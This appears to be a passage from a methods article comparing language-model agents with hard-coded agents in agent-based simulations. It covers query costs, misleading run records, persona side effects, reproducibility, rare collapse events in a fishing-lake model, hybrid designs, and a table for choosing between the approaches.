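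For agents without memory, the modeler can work out when measuring their responses becomes cheaper than running them. Suppose the agents can face $S$ different situations, the modeler collects $n$ answers for each, and one full run takes $q$ queries. Measuring is cheaper if the modeler needs more than

$$R=\frac{nS}{q}$$

runs. In Baumann and Starnini's study of social media posts, $n$ was 200. The full simulations had 1,000 agents and 100 runs at each of twelve starting shares. If each agent answers about once per run, $q$ is 1,000, and one post on one network takes 1.2 million queries. The real number differs somewhat, because the program never asks the agents that start the cascade but asks some others several times.

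On a network where nobody has more than ten contacts, an agent can face only 55 combinations of how many contacts it has and how many of them have shared the post. Measuring all 55 takes 11,000 queries, which saves queries overall after 11 runs. On the network with hubs, agents have up to 155 contacts, so covering them required more than 10,000 situations and over two million queries per post. This saves queries only after more than 2,000 runs, which is more than the 1,200 runs on any one network but fewer than the 3,600 on all three.

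With the table, Baumann and Starnini can predict the same post's spread on any network within the measured range without another query. They need a new table for each new post or language model. The modeler can save queries by measuring rare situations less often than common ones, or by fitting a smooth curve through the table. The lake has far too many situations to measure, so building a table would never save more queries than it used.

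### Explaining, changing and repeating behavior

A record of a run can help explain what language-model agents did, but it can also mislead. In SILICA's naming game, pairs of agents had to agree on one of ten names. Agents running on several of the models seemed to agree instantly, and for the five models with saved records, the agents matched in all of the first twenty meetings. Bin Tareaf first concluded that the agents were not negotiating.

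However, all the agents had seen the names in the same order, and the winning name was always the first on the list. When each agent got its own shuffled list, these five models needed 75 to 129 meetings to settle on a name, up from about 50. In a hard-coded model, the order of a list could matter only if the modeler wrote a rule that used it.

It is also easier to change one tendency at a time in a formula than in a language model. *General Social Agents* describes a way to write numbers into a prompt, such as a weight on the agent's own payoff, and adjust them until the agent's choices match the data. But the models in Abels and colleagues' games did not always respond in proportion to their personas, and a language model may not respond in proportion to these numbers either.

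A prompt can also change more than the modeler intended. A self-interested persona in SILICA ended all cooperation in two models, as one might expect. It also made Llama-3.1 agents go from never agreeing on a name to always agreeing, although selfish and unselfish agents both benefit from a match. A modeler who used this persona to vary only selfishness would also have changed the group's ability to coordinate.

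Some of SILICA's models would be hard to describe with any utility function. In a bargaining game, Bin Tareaf offered responders 10 to 50 points and changed the rules so that refusing earned 40. Only one of the twelve models consistently refused the offers below 40 and accepted the rest. Another accepted every offer. A table of responses could reproduce that model's choices, whereas a utility function that values points would predict that it refuses offers below 40.

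Language models have a clear advantage when the outcome depends on what agents say to each other. A formula can include the number of tons a group agreed on, but not a persuasive argument or a promise with an unexpected condition. Language models also don't need a new rule for each new environment. The prompts from *General Social Agents* worked unchanged in all the sampled games. The researchers could not run an ordinary level-k model for comparison, because they had no general way to decide what a level-0 player would do in each game.

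Repeating a study exactly requires a fixed copy of the language model. Baumann and Starnini chose the open-weight Mistral 7B partly to make their measurements reproducible. If a model runs only on a provider's servers, another team may be unable to repeat the study after the provider changes or withdraws the model. The fitted parameters of a hard-coded agent would still be available, but they would describe a model that nobody could test again.

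### Failures too rare to record

If one lake in a thousand collapses, a modeler needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. With language-model agents, that takes about 180,000 replies. Hard-coded fishers can produce thousands of such collapses with little computation, but the estimated rate may be badly wrong.

Suppose the plan's 40 calibration runs contain 2,400 decisions, and no agent ever tries to empty the lake. If the decisions are independent, the true rate could still be anywhere from zero to 0.12% per decision, and the upper limit would affect about 7% of runs. Because the data contain no examples of the failure, the simulated rate will depend mostly on the shape of the choice rule and its lapse rate.

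The two methods work better together here. The modeler can use hard-coded agents to find dangerous situations, such as a low stock after two greedy catches, and then start many runs with language-model agents from those situations. If 30% of these runs collapse, the modeler still needs to measure how often real groups get into such a situation, which is easier than measuring collapse directly because it happens more often. The modeler should copy the earlier history from recorded runs where possible, because an invented history might contain behavior that the language model would never produce.

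### Combining the two kinds of agent

To save queries, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Agency in Agent-based Models*, query a language model for one representative of each group of similar people in a simulated city, instead of for every resident. If 10,000 agents fall into 20 groups, each step takes 20 queries.

Copying a single answer to a whole group would exaggerate random variation, however. If 500 similar agents each have a 30% chance of joining a boycott, usually between 130 and 170 of them will join, but if one agent answers for all of them, either all 500 join or none do. The modeler should ask for several answers per group, estimate the probability from them, and draw each agent's action separately. The agents in a group must also face the same situation, so grouping them by age alone would hide the effect of how many contacts each one has.

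Trained surrogates, like Itkin's, go further and replace the queries with a statistical model fitted to recorded runs. They need no theory of why agents act as they do, but the epidemic surrogates of Dyer and colleagues show the risk of using a surrogate outside the conditions it was trained on.

A language model can also write the agent's rule. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and colleagues have language models write strategies as code, which the simulation then runs. Five fishers would need five programs, and the simulation could then run any number of times without calling the language model again. Researchers can read each program before it runs.

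A program that a language model writes in advance will follow its rule even if other agents act in ways the rule wasn't designed for, whereas an agent that the model controls month by month can change its approach. If deployed systems will run code written by a language model, simulations using these programs sample the target behavior directly. If deployed agents will query the model before each action, the programs are surrogates and need to be tested against held-out behavior from such agents. The modeler should also collect many programs from the same prompt, since a single program can't show how much they vary.

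Finally, a simulation can include a few language-model agents and hard-code the rest. Larooij and Törnberg mention HiSim, a simulation of Twitter that saves computation by using conventional agents for the less important users. This design suits questions about one influential agent, such as whether a persuasive fisher can talk the others into overfishing. The answer depends heavily on how the hard-coded fishers respond to persuasion, so the modeler should measure that response in language-model agents before writing the rule.

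### Choosing an approach

The choice depends mainly on whose behavior the simulation has to predict and how many conditions it has to cover.

| Question about | Start with | Before relying on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing language-model agents in a few conditions | Runs of those agents | Record enough whole groups, with several wordings of the prompt |
| The same agents in hundreds of conditions, or with one tendency changed | Calibrated hard-coded agents | Pass a held-out test that includes changed conditions |
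| Promises, persuasion or bargaining in free text | Language-model agents, at least for those who talk | Compare talking groups with silent ones |
| A rare failure | Hard-coded agents to find dangerous situations, then language-model agents started from them | Check how often recorded groups reach those situations |
| Models that do not exist yet | Hard-coded agents with a wide range of parameters | State the forecast as a condition, and measure each new model when it appears |
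| People | A simple rule and a language model, side by side | Test both on human data from a second setting |

For existing language-model agents, the modeler can delay choosing between the two approaches, because both begin with recorded runs. If 38 of the first 40 groups empty the lake, the 95% interval for the collapse rate is 83% to 99%, which may answer the question without a simulation. If the answer is less clear or new conditions come up, the same 40 runs can serve as calibration data.
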